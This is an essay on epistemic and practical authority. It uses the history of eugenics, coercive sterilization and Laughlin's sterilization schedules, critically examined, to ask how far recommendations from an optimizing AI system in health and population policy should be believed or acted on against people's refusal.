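# Deference to Optimizing Authority: What Coercive Eugenics and Population Control Imply for AI Advice

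## What are eugenics and deference to an optimizing authority?

Eugenics is the attempt to change a population's inherited traits by influencing who has children. It began in Britain in the late nineteenth century as a proposed science, and by the 1920s it was a movement with supporters across the industrialized world. Governments that adopted its ideas sterilized hundreds of thousands of people, and in Germany doctors went on to kill patients. Population control overlaps with eugenics but aims more at the number of births than at the traits of the children. In India and China, it also led officials to push people into surgery they did not want.

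Few of the legislators, judges and hospital superintendents behind these policies had studied heredity. They trusted experts who had, many of them eminent. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's timeline *Eugenics* lists Alexander Graham Bell among the backers of the Eugenics Record Office, the American movement's research centre. Another backer was the Nobel-winning geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who later became an outspoken critic.

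### Believing an expert and obeying one

Deference means adopting a judgement because a source gave it, not because one has weighed the reasons oneself. In *Doctor Knows Best*, the philosopher Popowicz (2021) recalls having a spreading rash and suspecting a new foam mattress. The dermatologist said to forget about the mattress, and Popowicz dropped the idea without learning anything new about mattresses or skin.

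Deferring to an authority can be sensible. An epistemic authority is a source that is more likely than oneself to be right about some subject, and most of what anyone knows about medicine or physics comes from such sources. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, adds that the advantage has to be substantial. If one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, we would not normally treat the first as an authority for the second. The advantage also holds only for a particular subject and time. A source that really has the advantage is also different from one that people only believe has it, and this difference matters a good deal for the history of eugenics.

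Philosophers disagree about how complete deference should be. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons on the question, because a layperson who also weighs private hunches will drift from the better judge's view, and so from the truth. Critics reply that this leaves people with beliefs they cannot connect to anything else they know. Popowicz adds that the expert may lack some of the evidence and that the layperson can sometimes supply it. Even defenders of strong deference need to let people stop deferring in some cases. Jäger repeats Zagzebski's example of a trusted doctor who one day prescribes 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop treating that doctor as an authority, and can reach that conclusion without medical training, for instance by finding that other doctors disagree.

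Practical authority is a right or power to decide what others must do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a directive from someone with this authority, which is a reason to act, from a doctor's diagnosis, which is a reason to believe something.

If a doctor tells a woman that she will probably die within a year without an operation, she would be wise to believe the prognosis. But if she understands what she has heard and still refuses, the doctor may not operate, even if every doctor in the hospital recommends it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention on a capable adult without her consent is impermissible even when physicians recommend it and other people would benefit.

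Patients sometimes die because of this rule. The usual defence is that a prognosis settles only part of the decision. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion, for example, may agree with every medical fact and still put faith first. This defence does not cover a patient who refuses safe and urgent surgery out of a plain misunderstanding, since that refusal hardly expresses a considered view of life. Doctors still may not force the surgery on the patient, and philosophers still argue about what justifies the rule in such cases. The rule has an exception for severe danger to third parties, and eugenicists made claims of that sort on behalf of children not yet born.

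Knowledge often brings power. Jäger's example is the head of a fire department, who gives orders because she knows more than others about fires. But somebody appointed her to that role, and her authority covers only fires. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whose account of political authority Zagzebski adapted, allows for limits of this kind. For example, a manager's instruction can displace an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but leave in place the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral.

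An objective is the quantity that a policy or system is designed to raise or lower, such as the number of births or the share of people with some trait. A constraint is a limit that the policy may not cross, however much crossing it would improve the objective. A hospital might have the objective of reducing deaths from cancer and the constraint that nobody undergoes surgery without agreeing to it. Some patients who refuse surgery will then die when it could have saved them, and the hospital accepts those deaths to keep the constraint. An optimizing authority is an expert, institution or machine whose advice is presented to people as the best way to raise or lower some measured quantity.

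### Galton's programme

Francis Galton, an English statistician and cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in an 1883 footnote, from the Greek for "good in stock". Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton* reprints the footnote. Galton's definition included a ranking of human groups from the beginning, because eugenics was to be the study of every influence, not only the choice of mates, that helped "the more suitable races or strains of blood" to outbreed and replace the others more quickly.

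In *Eugenics*, a lecture to the Sociological Society in London, Galton (1904) explained what he meant by improvement. Because people disagree about what makes a good character, he proposed to "leave morals as far as possible out of the discussion". To show that this was possible, he imagined a wise sparrow going round the zoo at night, collecting the animals' opinions on morality. Predators and prey would never agree, but all of them would accept that it is better to be healthy than sick, and vigorous than weak. Galton concluded that eugenics could aim at the best specimens of each kind and let them settle the rest among themselves.

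The argument is weaker than it looks because Galton's own list of qualities included not only health, energy and ability but also "manliness and courteous disposition", which animals in a zoo would not choose. His statement of the aim has the same problem. He wanted "the useful classes" to contribute more than their proportion to the next generation. Their contribution can be counted, and Galton was proud of how exactly the mathematics of kinship could now be done, but deciding which classes are useful is a moral judgment that has to come first.

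The methods Galton proposed in the lecture were mild. He asked for research into heredity, a register of "thriving" families and social disapproval of unsuitable marriages. He hoped eugenics would enter the national conscience "like a new religion". He warned against haste because he feared that excited promises of a golden age would fail and discredit the science, but he did not mention how hasty action might affect the people subjected to it.

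*Eugenic Thinking and the Cognitive Sciences* (Wilson, 2024) sets out the standard division between positive eugenics, which aims to increase desirable traits in the next generation, and negative eugenics, which aims to reduce undesirable ones. In practice, the first meant encouraging some people to have children and the second meant stopping others. Galton's lecture was mostly about encouragement. *Parenthood and Race Culture* (Saleeby, 1909), a general introduction that the British physician Caleb Saleeby dedicated to Galton, devotes a chapter to prevention and proposes to interfere "as far as may be" with parenthood among people with transmissible disorders.

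Saleeby also called eugenics "the final and only judge of all proposals and principles". Taken literally, that is an objective with no constraints. Yet he was fairly careful in the same book. He trusted educated public opinion more than legislation, except for certain transmissible diseases, which he thought it should be as much a crime to pass on as murder. He also dismissed the statistics that claimed to measure the inheritance of tuberculosis. Indiana's compulsory sterilization law was already two years old when his book came out.

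### Sterilization and its scale

Coercive sterilization is surgery that ends a person's ability to have children, done without free and informed consent. Surgeons usually performed vasectomies on men. They tied women's Fallopian tubes, which was riskier, though doctors in Germany sometimes used X-rays or radium instead. Several thousand people, disproportionately women, died of the operations there.

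Indiana's 1907 sterilization law was the first to take effect in the United States. Pennsylvania's legislature had passed one in 1905, but the governor vetoed it. Other states followed, especially after the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. In Europe, according to Wilson, the first such laws came into force in 1929, in Denmark and the Swiss canton of Vaud. About 70% of the traits mentioned in American and Canadian sterilization laws concerned cognitive ability or mental health. The most common was "feeble-mindedness", a loose label then used for people officials judged to have low intelligence.

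Some of these laws included procedures that look like safeguards on paper. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* (Tabery, Novak and colleagues, 2023) examines the records of Utah, whose law provided for notice, a hearing, a consent form and an appeal. But the consent did not have to be the patient's own. Some patients could leave the institution only if they were sterilized, and some did not understand that they had been. In 1928, a teenage girl told her religious leader that a relative had repeatedly raped her. He did not believe her, and the state hospital admitted her, diagnosed her as a "moron" and sterilized her. The study confirmed 830 sterilizations between 1925 and 1974. Among patients whose age could be determined, the largest group was 15 to 19, and one child was under ten.

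Utah's programme also continued after the theory behind it lost support. As geneticists undermined the case that such traits passed simply from parent to child, the legislature changed the test in 1961. Officials no longer had to show a hereditary defect and only had to find that a person was unlikely to be a fit parent.

National totals of people sterilized depend on which operations are counted. For the United States, Tabery and colleagues report that over 60,000 people were sterilized under the eugenics programmes of 32 states. NHGRI's *Eugenics and Scientific Racism* also gives over 60,000, but for 30 states, and *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* gives almost 70,000. These figures exclude a later wave of operations. According to The Conversation's *Forced sterilization policies in the US targeted minorities and those with disabilities*, federal programmes such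 as Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, began to pay for sterilizations without patients' consent in the 1960s and 1970s. Including these later operations roughly triples the American total, but only the earlier ones took place under eugenics laws.

The most common figure for Germany is 400,000 sterilizations. Wilson places all of them before war began in 1939, while NHGRI spreads them over the whole Nazi period, which is the safer reading. Herrmann and Braun's *Das Gesetz, das nicht aufhebbar ist*, a study of how West Germany and then reunified Germany treated the victims, puts the minimum at 360,000. Estimates of the killings differ much more. NHGRI counts at least 70,000 adults and 5,200 children. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates 250,000 deaths because it includes patients whom staff starved or overdosed after the gassings stopped in August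 1941. The gassings alone killed more than 70,000, so the lower figure seems to leave out most of the later deaths.

| Programme | Years | Best estimate | Source | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: sterilization under state eugenics laws | 1907 to 1970s | over 60,000 | Tabery and colleagues | almost 70,000 (*Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care*) |
| United States: federally funded sterilization without consent | 1960s and 1970s | over 100,000 | The Conversation | 100,000 to 150,000 (*Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care*) |
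| Germany: forced sterilization | 1934 to 1945 | about 400,000 | NHGRI | at least 360,000 (Herrmann and Braun) |
| Germany: killing of patients | 1939 to 1945 | about 250,000 | United States Holocaust Memorial Museum | at least 75,200 (NHGRI) |

Sweden also sterilized people under eugenic laws, from the mid-1930s to the mid-1970s, and Japan did so from 1948 to 1996. Each country sterilized tens of thousands of people, some with questionable consent and some with none. India's most aggressive sterilization drive came during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when the government suspended civil liberties, and China's campaigns accompanied the one-child policy, which ran from about 1980 to 2015. In India and China the operations number in the millions, and it is much harder to say what share of them was coerced.

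### The question about AI

Eugenic advice went wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. Much of the science was false, so the officials who deferred to it mistook an apparent epistemic authority for a real one. But even if the science had been sound, it would not have given a hospital superintendent the right to decide whether a patient had children, just as a correct prognosis does not give a doctor the right to operate on a woman who refuses.

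An AI system might be better than any official at predicting which policy will lower a birth rate, or better than any doctor at predicting which patients will be glad of a treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on consent imagines patients refusing an intervention that a highly reliable algorithm or language model predicts they would welcome. Critics could then no longer object that the experts had their facts wrong, but they could still object to who makes the decision. Ignoring good advice is also dangerous, since people die of treatable diseases that way.

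Respected experts with measured goals were badly wrong about eugenics, and for decades the people with the power to stop them mostly went along. When an AI system recommends a course of action in population, health or reproductive policy, how far should a ministry, a clinic or a patient believe the recommendation, and who, if anyone, may act on it despite a refusal?

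## How did eugenics gain the authority of science?

Eugenics was first based at a university in London. Galton opened a small Eugenics Record Office there in 1904 with one research fellow and one assistant, according to the *Legacies Digital Library*, an online collection of its publications. The office closed in 1906, and Karl Pearson, a mathematician at University College London and one of the founders of modern statistics, took over its work and ran it as the Galton Eugenics Laboratory. Galton left money in his will for a professorship of eugenics, which Pearson took up in 1911. Less than thirty years after Galton's footnote, eugenics had a professorship, a laboratory and a series of memoirs full of correlation tables. Pearson's methods advanced statistics, and statisticians still use some of them. He could use them to measure how closely children resembled their parents, but a correlation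 alone could not separate the effects of heredity from those of a shared home.

The campaigners were a different group, the Eugenics Education Society, founded in London in 1907. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) describes it as first and foremost a propaganda organisation. By the First World War it had more than 1,000 members, including doctors, lawyers, clergy and politicians. Its leaders thought it crucial to win over the professional experts in heredity. Among those experts, Pearson's school, which worked with statistics, was quarrelling with the Mendelians, who followed Gregor Mendel, whose experiments with peas had shown some traits passing to offspring in regular ratios. The society's president, a barrister, told both sides in his 1910 address that eugenics needed them.

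Some geneticists readily accepted eugenics, so a politician who wanted an independent opinion on it might well have consulted one of its supporters. Reginald Punnett of Cambridge ended an early genetics textbook, in 1905, by claiming that "Education is to man what manure is to the pea". In 1912 he told the First International Eugenics Congress in London that feeblemindedness followed Mendel's rules strictly. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, had welcomed the delegates, and Punnett held a Cambridge chair named after him. The two men later became the first two presidents of the Genetical Society, the geneticists' professional body.

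William Bateson, who gave genetics its name, approved of the eugenicists' aims but would not join them. He told them in 1921 that alliances between pure and applied science were as dangerous as those of spiders, in which one partner tends to get eaten. In February 1927, the year after Bateson died, the Eugenics Society sent a circular to the Genetical Society's members, as Aylward and colleagues recount. It was signed by five scientists who belonged to both societies, and it argued that public men and doctors would never fully appreciate heredity without the biologists' support. The Eugenics Society was then campaigning for a sterilization bill, which Parliament defeated in 1931, and it fairly clearly wanted the biologists' names to give that campaign scientific authority.

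### The Eugenics Record Office

The American movement had more money. Charles Davenport, a Harvard-trained biologist, ran a marine laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island. Eugenics Archive's *Eugenics Record Office (ERO)* describes how he persuaded the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a leading private funder of research, to open a station for the study of evolution next door in 1903. In 1910 he approached Mary Harriman, a railroad magnate's widow. Philanthropy Daily quotes a booklet from that year in which he complained that donors had given tens of millions to relieve the weak and the sick, and argued that "ten millions to Eugenics" would do far more good than ten millions to charity.

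Harriman paid for a Eugenics Record Office, which opened that October with Davenport as director and Harry Laughlin running it day to day. DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*, from the office's own papers, puts her endowment at $500,000, but its cost summary counts the endowment as a quarter of a total just over $1 million. The $500,000 is therefore more likely to be roughly everything she gave. She handed the office to the Carnegie Institution in 1918. By the office's reckoning, income from her endowment covered most of the later costs, which would mean that the Carnegie Institution paid very little and mainly contributed its name.

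Davenport also recruited a board of scientific directors. The New York Times' *Harriman philanthropy to have a board of scientific directors* lists Alexander Graham Bell as chairman, along with a pathologist and another physician from Johns Hopkins, a Harvard psychiatrist and the Yale economist Irving Fisher. DNALC's *Eugenics Record Office, board of scientific directors and functions* also lists the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, the only member besides Davenport who studied heredity for a living. A reader could easily be impressed by the members' combined fame without asking what each was famous for, which in Bell's case was the telephone.

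One of the board's aims was to study "the best methods of restricting the strains that produce the defective and delinquent classes". The board had therefore already assumed that such strains existed.

Word of the office reached people who would never read its bulletins. *The science of eugenics and sex-life, love, marriage, maternity*, a popular manual by Hadden, Robinson and Melendy, said on a page about sterilization that Harriman was spending "millions of dollars" on the betterment of the race, several times the true figure.

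Laughlin's expertise was in animals, particularly thoroughbred horses, and he knew a great deal about breeding experiments, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Eugenics Fieldworkers Training Class, B, 1913*. A horse breeder's knowledge is genuine, but it depends on conditions that people do not meet. Owners agree that they want speed, can time it with a stopwatch, and decide which animals mate. Laughlin nevertheless became the movement's main link to lawmakers. Haney's *Model Heredity* traces how he carried Davenport's studies into legislation. He later gave expert evidence in the case that became *Buck v. Bell*.

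Institutions also linked farming to social policy. The American Breeders' Association, a body of livestock and plant breeders, had a eugenics committee that reported in 1912 on ways to stop "defective" people from having children. The association's magazine became the *Journal of Heredity*. Its editor, Paul Popenoe, had no formal scientific training (Hektoen International, 2024). He gave the journal the purpose of improving "plants, animals, and human racial stocks". According to the contents lists at the Eugenics Archive, one 1934 volume contained a study of identical twins raised apart, a note on a mutation that causes woolly hair, and an article by Popenoe on Germany's new sterilization law.

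### How fieldworkers made the data

Geneticists who worked on peas or flies could arrange the matings they needed. The Record Office could not do this with people, so it sent fieldworkers to collect family histories. Between 1910 and 1924 it trained 258 fieldworkers, mostly women, in a summer course. Many already had some scientific or medical education, and they were not simply careless.

In *The Study of Human Heredity*, Davenport, Laughlin and colleagues (1911) told the eugenics fieldworker to read a patient's file at the institution, then pay the patient a friendly visit and collect relatives' addresses. Next she was to interview the family, their friends and their doctor, returning several times if necessary. She was then to draw a chart with squares for men and circles for women, and mark them F for feebleminded, A for alcoholic, Sx for sexually immoral or W for a tramp. Further abbreviations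 included "sh" for shiftlessness, alongside codes for goitre and kidney disease. On the finished chart, a neighbour's opinion that an uncle was lazy looked much the same as a doctor's diagnosis.

In the manual, Davenport and colleagues sensibly told fieldworkers not to let Mendel's rules prejudice them, to confirm statements with a second independent witness, and not to mark someone normal merely because they had heard nothing against that person. But two witnesses from the same village may be repeating the same gossip, and the manual's instructions on feeblemindedness undid much of this caution.

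These instructions depended on the idea of a recessive trait, which appears only in a child who inherits it from both parents. Two parents can each carry such a trait without showing it, and on average a quarter of their children will then show it. If both parents show it, all their children should too. The manual correctly gave albinism as an example, and in the same sentence gave feeblemindedness as another. When a feebleminded person had two normal parents, the theory implied that each parent probably had a feebleminded relative. It was therefore "the business of the field worker to make a special search" for such relatives.

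This search could hardly have failed to support the hypothesis, though the manual presented it as a test. "Feebleminded" was such a loose label that a worker who kept looking through grandparents, great-uncles and cousins would find someone to fit it in most families. She needed to look just as hard through the relatives of people with no feebleminded children to learn anything from the search. Even then, poverty or poor schooling in both generations might explain a difference between the two groups.

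Some inconsistencies in the evidence were removed after the fieldworkers sent in their reports. A paper at iCHSTM (2013), a history of science congress, uses the letters of two women fieldworkers to trace the making of a 1919 study of Minnesota families. County officials, neighbours and eugenicists had told conflicting stories, and the published version turned them into one account of degeneracy. Some officials may also have used the research to deal with families they considered a burden on the county. The trainees joked about the method. The Eugenics Archive holds a pedigree of the "Homokak Family: A Nut Study", drawn up by the class of 1923.

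### Goddard's mental ages

The joke was aimed at Henry Goddard, a psychologist who helped write the manual and directed research at a training school for "feeble-minded" children in Vineland, New Jersey. Goddard used the graded questions that the French psychologist Alfred Binet had devised for schoolchildren. An adult who could answer only the questions a typical nine-year-old could answer had a "mental age" of nine. Goddard coined the word "moron" for people with mental ages of roughly eight to twelve. With these tests, a superintendent could record an impression that someone was a bit slow as a number.

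Goddard (1912), in *The Kallikak Family*, begins with a woman he calls Deborah, who had lived at Vineland since she was eight. Four tests in 1910 and 1911 put her mental age at nine. She lost marks for saying that a fork is "to eat with", because nine-year-olds were expected to define an object by more than its use. She also lost marks for not knowing money, which she had probably rarely handled. By her early twenties she could read band music on the cornet, run an electric sewing machine, build furniture and teach another resident to upholster a chair. Goddard described her as a typical moron and wrote that she would lead a vicious and criminal life if she ever left.

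He then traced her ancestry back to a soldier of the American Revolution, whom he called Martin Kallikak. Martin had a son by a "nameless feeble-minded girl" he met in a tavern, and later married a woman of good family. Goddard counted 480 descendants of the tavern girl's son, of whom 143 were feebleminded and 46 normal. He found 496 descendants of the marriage, all normal. He called this a natural experiment that a biologist could hardly have improved.

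Most of these people had never taken a test. Many were dead, and the fieldworker, Elizabeth Kite, judged people she had not met by how others spoke of them. She judged some of the living on sight. Goddard printed her verdict on a boy who had lost his hearing to scarlet fever: "A glance sufficed to establish his mentality". Goddard also discounted some test results. Deborah's two youngest half-siblings tested normal for their ages, but he wrote that they would probably develop the defect later.

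The other 291 of the 480 descendants were unknown or doubtful, so feebleminded people made up three-quarters of those Goddard classified but only 30% of the whole line. Two of Deborah's great-grandparents were both feebleminded by his account, so all their children should have been too. He noted one exception, a daughter who had grown up in a good family, but another daughter raised in a good family also showed no sign of the defect. Goddard did not pursue this pattern, which looks more like an effect of upbringing than of "bad stock".

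Goddard admitted in the book's preface that he had "drawn conclusions that do not seem scientifically warranted from the data", and that applying Mendel's law to human heredity was an assumption. He explained that he had drawn such firm conclusions for the benefit of lay readers, who were the least able to judge the evidence, and he asked scientists to wait for a larger book with the proof.

### Congresses, journals and apologies

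In September 1921 the American Museum of Natural History in New York hosted the Second International Eugenics Congress. Its president, the palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn, gave the opening address, and the journal *Science* printed it in full, as DeSalle (2021) recounts in *The Eugenics Movement in Retrospect*. The address was partly about politics, which was outside Osborn's scientific expertise. He warned that in parts of Europe "the worst elements of society have gained ascendancy".

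*From small beginnings* (2024) describes a public exhibition downstairs with rows of skulls, the preserved brain of a serial killer, charts on how migration eroded societies, and the IQ scores of immigrants arriving at Ellis Island. Visitors had no obvious way to tell these exhibits from the others in the museum. The IQ tests had grown out of ones Binet designed for schoolchildren.

The institutions involved have since acknowledged their part. The Carnegie Institution's president apologized in *Statement on Eugenics Research* (Isaacs, 2020) and conceded that its researchers had helped to lead the movement for more than thirty years with the support of mainstream American science. In its *Museum Statement on Eugenics* (2021), the American Museum of Natural History apologized for its role. *Science* admitted that it and its publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science,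 had "played a shameful and notable role in the scientific acceptance of eugenics" (quoted in BioEdge, *'Science' apologises for complicity in spreading the philosophy of eugenics*, 2021).

The American Society of Human Genetics, founded in 1948, examined its own past in *Facing Our History Building an Equitable Future* (2023). According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Genetics Society Issues Apology for Ties to Eugenics and Racism*, nine of the society's early leaders had held posts in the American Eugenics Society, three of them while president of the genetics society, so these ties continued after the Second World War.

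The Carnegie and museum statements both call eugenics pseudoscience. The label is fair given the evidence, but it can mislead readers about how eugenics looked in 1921. A careful layperson who checked eugenicists' credentials, publications and institutional backing would have found them all in order.

### Belief, career and prejudice

Many eugenicists probably believed what they said. Ludmerer points out in *Genetics and American Society* that a rigid belief in heredity was dominant among educated people between 1905 and 1930. Eugenics also had supporters who disliked the movement's snobbery. Class prejudice can hardly explain the views of the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who attacked eugenicists for opposing help to poor children. Yet Aylward and colleagues cite historical work showing that he took the value of a "socially responsible eugenics" for granted.

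The evidence for career interest is more circumstantial. Davenport's appeals to donors funded a sizable operation under his control at Cold Spring Harbor, and a survey from about 1919, listed by the Eugenics Archive, found fieldworkers earning 70% more than nurses. Fieldwork was a good job for women with scientific training and few other openings in research. But people can be paid for work they believe in, and ambition could also lead scientists to keep their distance from eugenics, as it did with Bateson, who wanted to protect the independence of a young science.

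A 1920 letter is evidence of prejudice, at least in Davenport's case. He asked Madison Grant, a well-known white supremacist, whether the country could build a wall high enough "to keep out these cheaper races" (quoted in Mental Floss). The Record Office's pedigrees had not shown that any race was "cheaper" than another.

*Simple Liars, Damned Liars, Davenport the Expert, and Scientific Critics of Eugenics*, a Harvard thesis (Morgan, 2024), tests whether Davenport simply misunderstood the science. It compares him with Thomas Hunt Morgan, the geneticist on his board who became a critic of eugenics, and concludes that the two men understood the science in substantially the same way. Davenport, it argues, reasoned as a scientist in some settings and as an advocate in others, depending on his interests. The warnings in his own fieldwork manual fit this reading, but they do not prove that he was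 lying about eugenics, since a person can know that the evidence for a conclusion is thin and still be sure of it. The thesis also finds that many scientists accepted the policies on weak evidence because they expected the policies to produce the missing data.

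## How did optimizing a population seem to justify coercion?

A reader could believe every pedigree that the Record Office published and still think the state should not operate on people who refused. Justifying compulsory surgery also required an argument about what a government may do to some people for the benefit of everyone else. Eugenicists rarely wrote this argument out in full, but most of its parts are in a report that a committee of the American Breeders' Association sent to the 1912 congress in London.

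### The committee's ten remedies

The association set up the committee in May 1911 to study "the best practical means for cutting off the defective germ-plasm" (germ-plasm then meant hereditary material). The goal was therefore already set, and the members had only to choose the method. Bleecker Van Wagenen of New York chaired the committee, and Laughlin was its secretary. They recruited 18 expert advisers, including Goddard for psychology, two lawyers, and Caroline Alexander for the "Woman's Viewpoint", but none to represent patients.

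Van Wagenen's *Preliminary Report of the Committee of the Eugenic Section* (1912) lists nine "socially unfit" classes: the feebleminded, paupers, criminals, epileptics, the insane, the constitutionally weak, people predisposed to specific diseases, the deformed, and the blind and deaf. He wrote that "their supply should, if possible, be eliminated from the human stock".

Van Wagenen conceded that nobody could count these classes accurately, but he estimated them anyway. The census of 1900 had found 634,877 people in custodial institutions, or 0.8% of the population. He thought it "conservative" to add at least 3,000,000 people, nearly 4%, who lived outside institutions but whom he considered just as defective. He placed another 7,000,000 on the borderline. These people looked after themselves and stayed out of trouble, if only barely, but he considered their blood too inferior for them to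 become parents of useful citizens. The three figures add up to about 14% of Americans.

Only the custody figure is a count. Van Wagenen also cited counts of people living outside institutions: 95,609 feebleminded people in 1890, and 64,763 blind and 89,287 deaf people in 1900. These total about 250,000, a twelfth of his 3,000,000. He gave no basis for the rest of the 3,000,000 or for any of the 7,000,000.

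The committee then listed ten remedies that people had proposed: segregation for life or for the reproductive years, sterilization, restrictive marriage laws, eugenic education, planned matings, better living conditions, polygamy, euthanasia, contraception and laissez-faire. Van Wagenen did not comment on euthanasia there or anywhere else in the report. The committee was only collecting options, so it would be unfair to read the list as a proposal to kill patients. But killing people and educating them could appear on the same list because the committee was comparing them as ways to reduce a number. Van Wagenen then asked which remedy suited which class, what each could achieve, and how to overcome the practical difficulties, but he did not ask whether the state should rule any of them out.

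His conclusions were more cautious than the list suggests. He thought scientists knew enough to select only "a few types" for compulsory sterilization, and that vasectomy might do more good through persuasion and consent. He also admitted that the laws passed in eight states were mostly the work of small groups of enthusiasts.

### Fifteen million operations

Laughlin was less cautious. In January 1914 he spoke at a meeting in Battle Creek, Michigan. According to the Race Betterment Foundation's *Proceedings of the First National Conference on Race Betterment* (1914), the meeting's stated purpose was to gather evidence of "degenerative tendencies" in America and promote remedies. In his paper, *Calculations on the Working Out of a Proposed Program of Sterilization*, Laughlin targeted the lowest 10% of the "human stock" and calculated that eliminating it would require 15 million sterilizations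 over about 65 years.

A lantern slide from about 1915, Eugenics Archive's *Working out of the segregation and sterilization program*, gives the assumptions behind a schedule of this kind. State institutions would take in people from the target group, keep them for five years on average, and sterilize any who were still fertile before releasing them and taking in the next group. Inmates had risen from 0.590% of the population in 1890 to 0.914% in 1910, and Laughlin assumed this share would keep growing. He also assumed the target group would outbreed everyone else by 5% every five years, and that the federal government would keep out immigrants who ranked below the better 90% of Americans.

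The arithmetic is roughly consistent. If a little under 1% of the population passes through the institutions every five years, it takes ten or eleven rounds, or just over fifty years, to reach a tenth of the population, and births during that time add more. But the calculation holds only if everyone in an institution belongs to the target group. Laughlin's group also included "unaffected" people, who had no defect themselves but came from families he thought carried one.

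Laughlin's programme of fifteen million operations in 65 years would have meant about 630 a day. American surgeons had sterilized about 3,000 people involuntarily by 1924, according to the Eugenics Archive's *Eugenic Sterilization Laws*, so his programme would have passed that total within five days. His target, the lowest tenth of the population, also had no natural end, because eliminating one lowest tenth would have left another.

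In the committee's fuller report that year, *Report of the Committee to Study and to Report on the Best Practical Means*, Laughlin called the "socially inadequate" a "social menace". He said that cutting off their defective traits resulted from "an awakened social conscience" and was consistent with humanitarianism and "national efficiency". Sefaria's *American Jewry and the Eugenics Movement* quotes him speaking more bluntly at Battle Creek: "Purify the breeding stock of the race at all costs."

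### The implied argument

Put together, the two committee reports and the schedule suggest an argument like this:

1. The quality of a population is a quantity that a government can raise or lower.
2. That quantity is falling.
3. Experts can identify the people who are causing the fall.
4. Preventing those people from having children would benefit everyone else by more than it would harm them.
5. So the state may compel them.

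Adding up the quality of a population requires a unit. The committee counted heads, so a deaf printer and a murderer each counted as one defective. Van Wagenen admitted that it was "impossible to measure the industrial and social handicap" caused by the people it counted, but in the next sentence he wrote that they were "doubtless" as great a drag on society as its leaders were a help. He also used "doubtless" for the figures of 3,000,000 and 7,000,000.

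Judging policies by one measure, the quality of the stock, could also make tuberculosis in the slums seem useful. Van Wagenen quoted a speech by Edward Devine, a sociologist at Columbia University, who complained that some eugenicists had begun to condemn efforts against child labour and infectious disease.

The committee claimed that the defective classes were growing rapidly, even as a proportion of the population. The share of Americans in institutions had grown, but that share depends on how many beds the states provide. The 1890 census found 5,254 feebleminded people inside institutions and 95,609 outside. Moving everyone from the second group into institutions would have multiplied the number in custody by about 19 without any new cases. The committee's own count of blind people fell from 64,763 in 1900 to 44,312 in 1910, though the two surveys probably used different definitions.

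**Could experts identify the cause?** Van Wagenen listed how to recognize carriers of "defective germ-plasm" among the questions still to answer. F. W. Hatch, who ran California's hospitals for the insane, was more confident, and told the committee that about 30% of the general population carried a "neuropathic taint". Hatch had found insanity or alcoholism in the families of only half the men his hospitals sterilized, but he argued that the real share was higher because many family histories were missing and the patients' symptoms pointed to disease in their ancestors. This argument assumes that the patients' conditions were inherited, which the family histories were supposed to show.

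Some psychiatrists of the period were sceptical. *A Study of Eugenic Forces*, a paper in a psychiatric journal, calls the question of whom to segregate "practically unanswerable". It opposes confining anyone on eugenic grounds alone and argues that keeping legal detention to a minimum serves eugenics best. Evidently, one could accept the eugenic objective and still reject the coercion. Even perfect diagnosis would not have been enough, because the genetics behind Laughlin's schedule also had problems.

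**Did the gain outweigh the harm?** The committee wanted about 1,200 case histories to learn how sterilization affected different kinds of people. By June 1912 it had just over 100, and eight states already had sterilization laws. Its findings on the effects of surgery dealt mainly with physical changes, sexual habits and safety, and did not cover whether patients later grieved for the children they could not have.

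Van Wagenen also worried that sterilizing men would not be enough. He compared poor women with stray dogs, arguing that castrating half the male mongrels might barely reduce the number of puppies. An effective programme might therefore have to sterilize "unprotected females" in large numbers. This objective led him towards the more dangerous surgery, even though he acknowledged that the operation on women was never entirely safe. One of the 94 women sterilized in California had died.

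Eugenicists had a better argument when they compared sterilization with confinement. The Human Betterment Foundation's later pamphlet, *Human Sterilization*, rejects doing nothing as disastrous for future generations, and keeping patients "under lock and key" for their reproductive years as too expensive. If the state is going to lock a woman up until she is past childbearing, she may well prefer an operation. But the authorities offering the operation are the same ones threatening to confine her. Van Wagenen describes a patient in Boston who had apparently recovered from insanity and could return to his job. The hospital's only objection to releasing him was that he might father more children. He first refused a vasectomy, then agreed after a meeting with the hospital authorities and his wife and went home, and the committee counted his agreement as consent.

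Even if all four premises were true, they would not show that the state may compel people. That conclusion also requires the premise that a government may impose any harm on a person if other people gain more in total. Eugenicists did not usually defend this premise. It is easy to overlook because governments do weigh gains against losses when they build roads or set taxes.

### A small gain for a million people

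Suppose an operation that prevents a woman from having children does her 100 units of harm and saves each of a million other people 0.001 units, perhaps a tiny amount of tax. The total gain is 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 units, which is 900 more than the harm. By this sum, the operation is worth doing, although none of the million would notice the difference.

Counting the harm as larger does not solve the problem, because a large enough population can outweigh any harm, however small each person's gain. If n people each gain b, their total gain outweighs a harm h whenever n × b is greater than h. In the United States of 1915, with roughly 100 million people, a gain of one millionth of a unit each would have matched the woman's 100 units. Under this kind of calculation, people have less protection when they live in a larger population.

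Some real gains come in such small pieces, and public spending is the obvious example. German officials later kept a ledger of what the state saved by killing patients.

### Weights and constraints

The sum above gives the woman's bodily integrity a weight of 100 units. One could raise that to 10,000, but a large enough gain can always exceed it. A constraint instead applies before any adding up. The government first removes every option that involves operating on a capable adult without her consent, then picks the option with the best results from those that remain. The million small gains therefore cannot justify the forced operation.

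This constraint removes compulsory sterilization from the committee's ten remedies and leaves education, better living conditions and voluntary contraception. It also leaves lifelong segregation, since locking someone up does not require surgery. Ruling out segregation takes a second constraint that protects liberty. A constraint prohibits only the acts it specifies, so the people who draft it have to foresee what officials might try instead.

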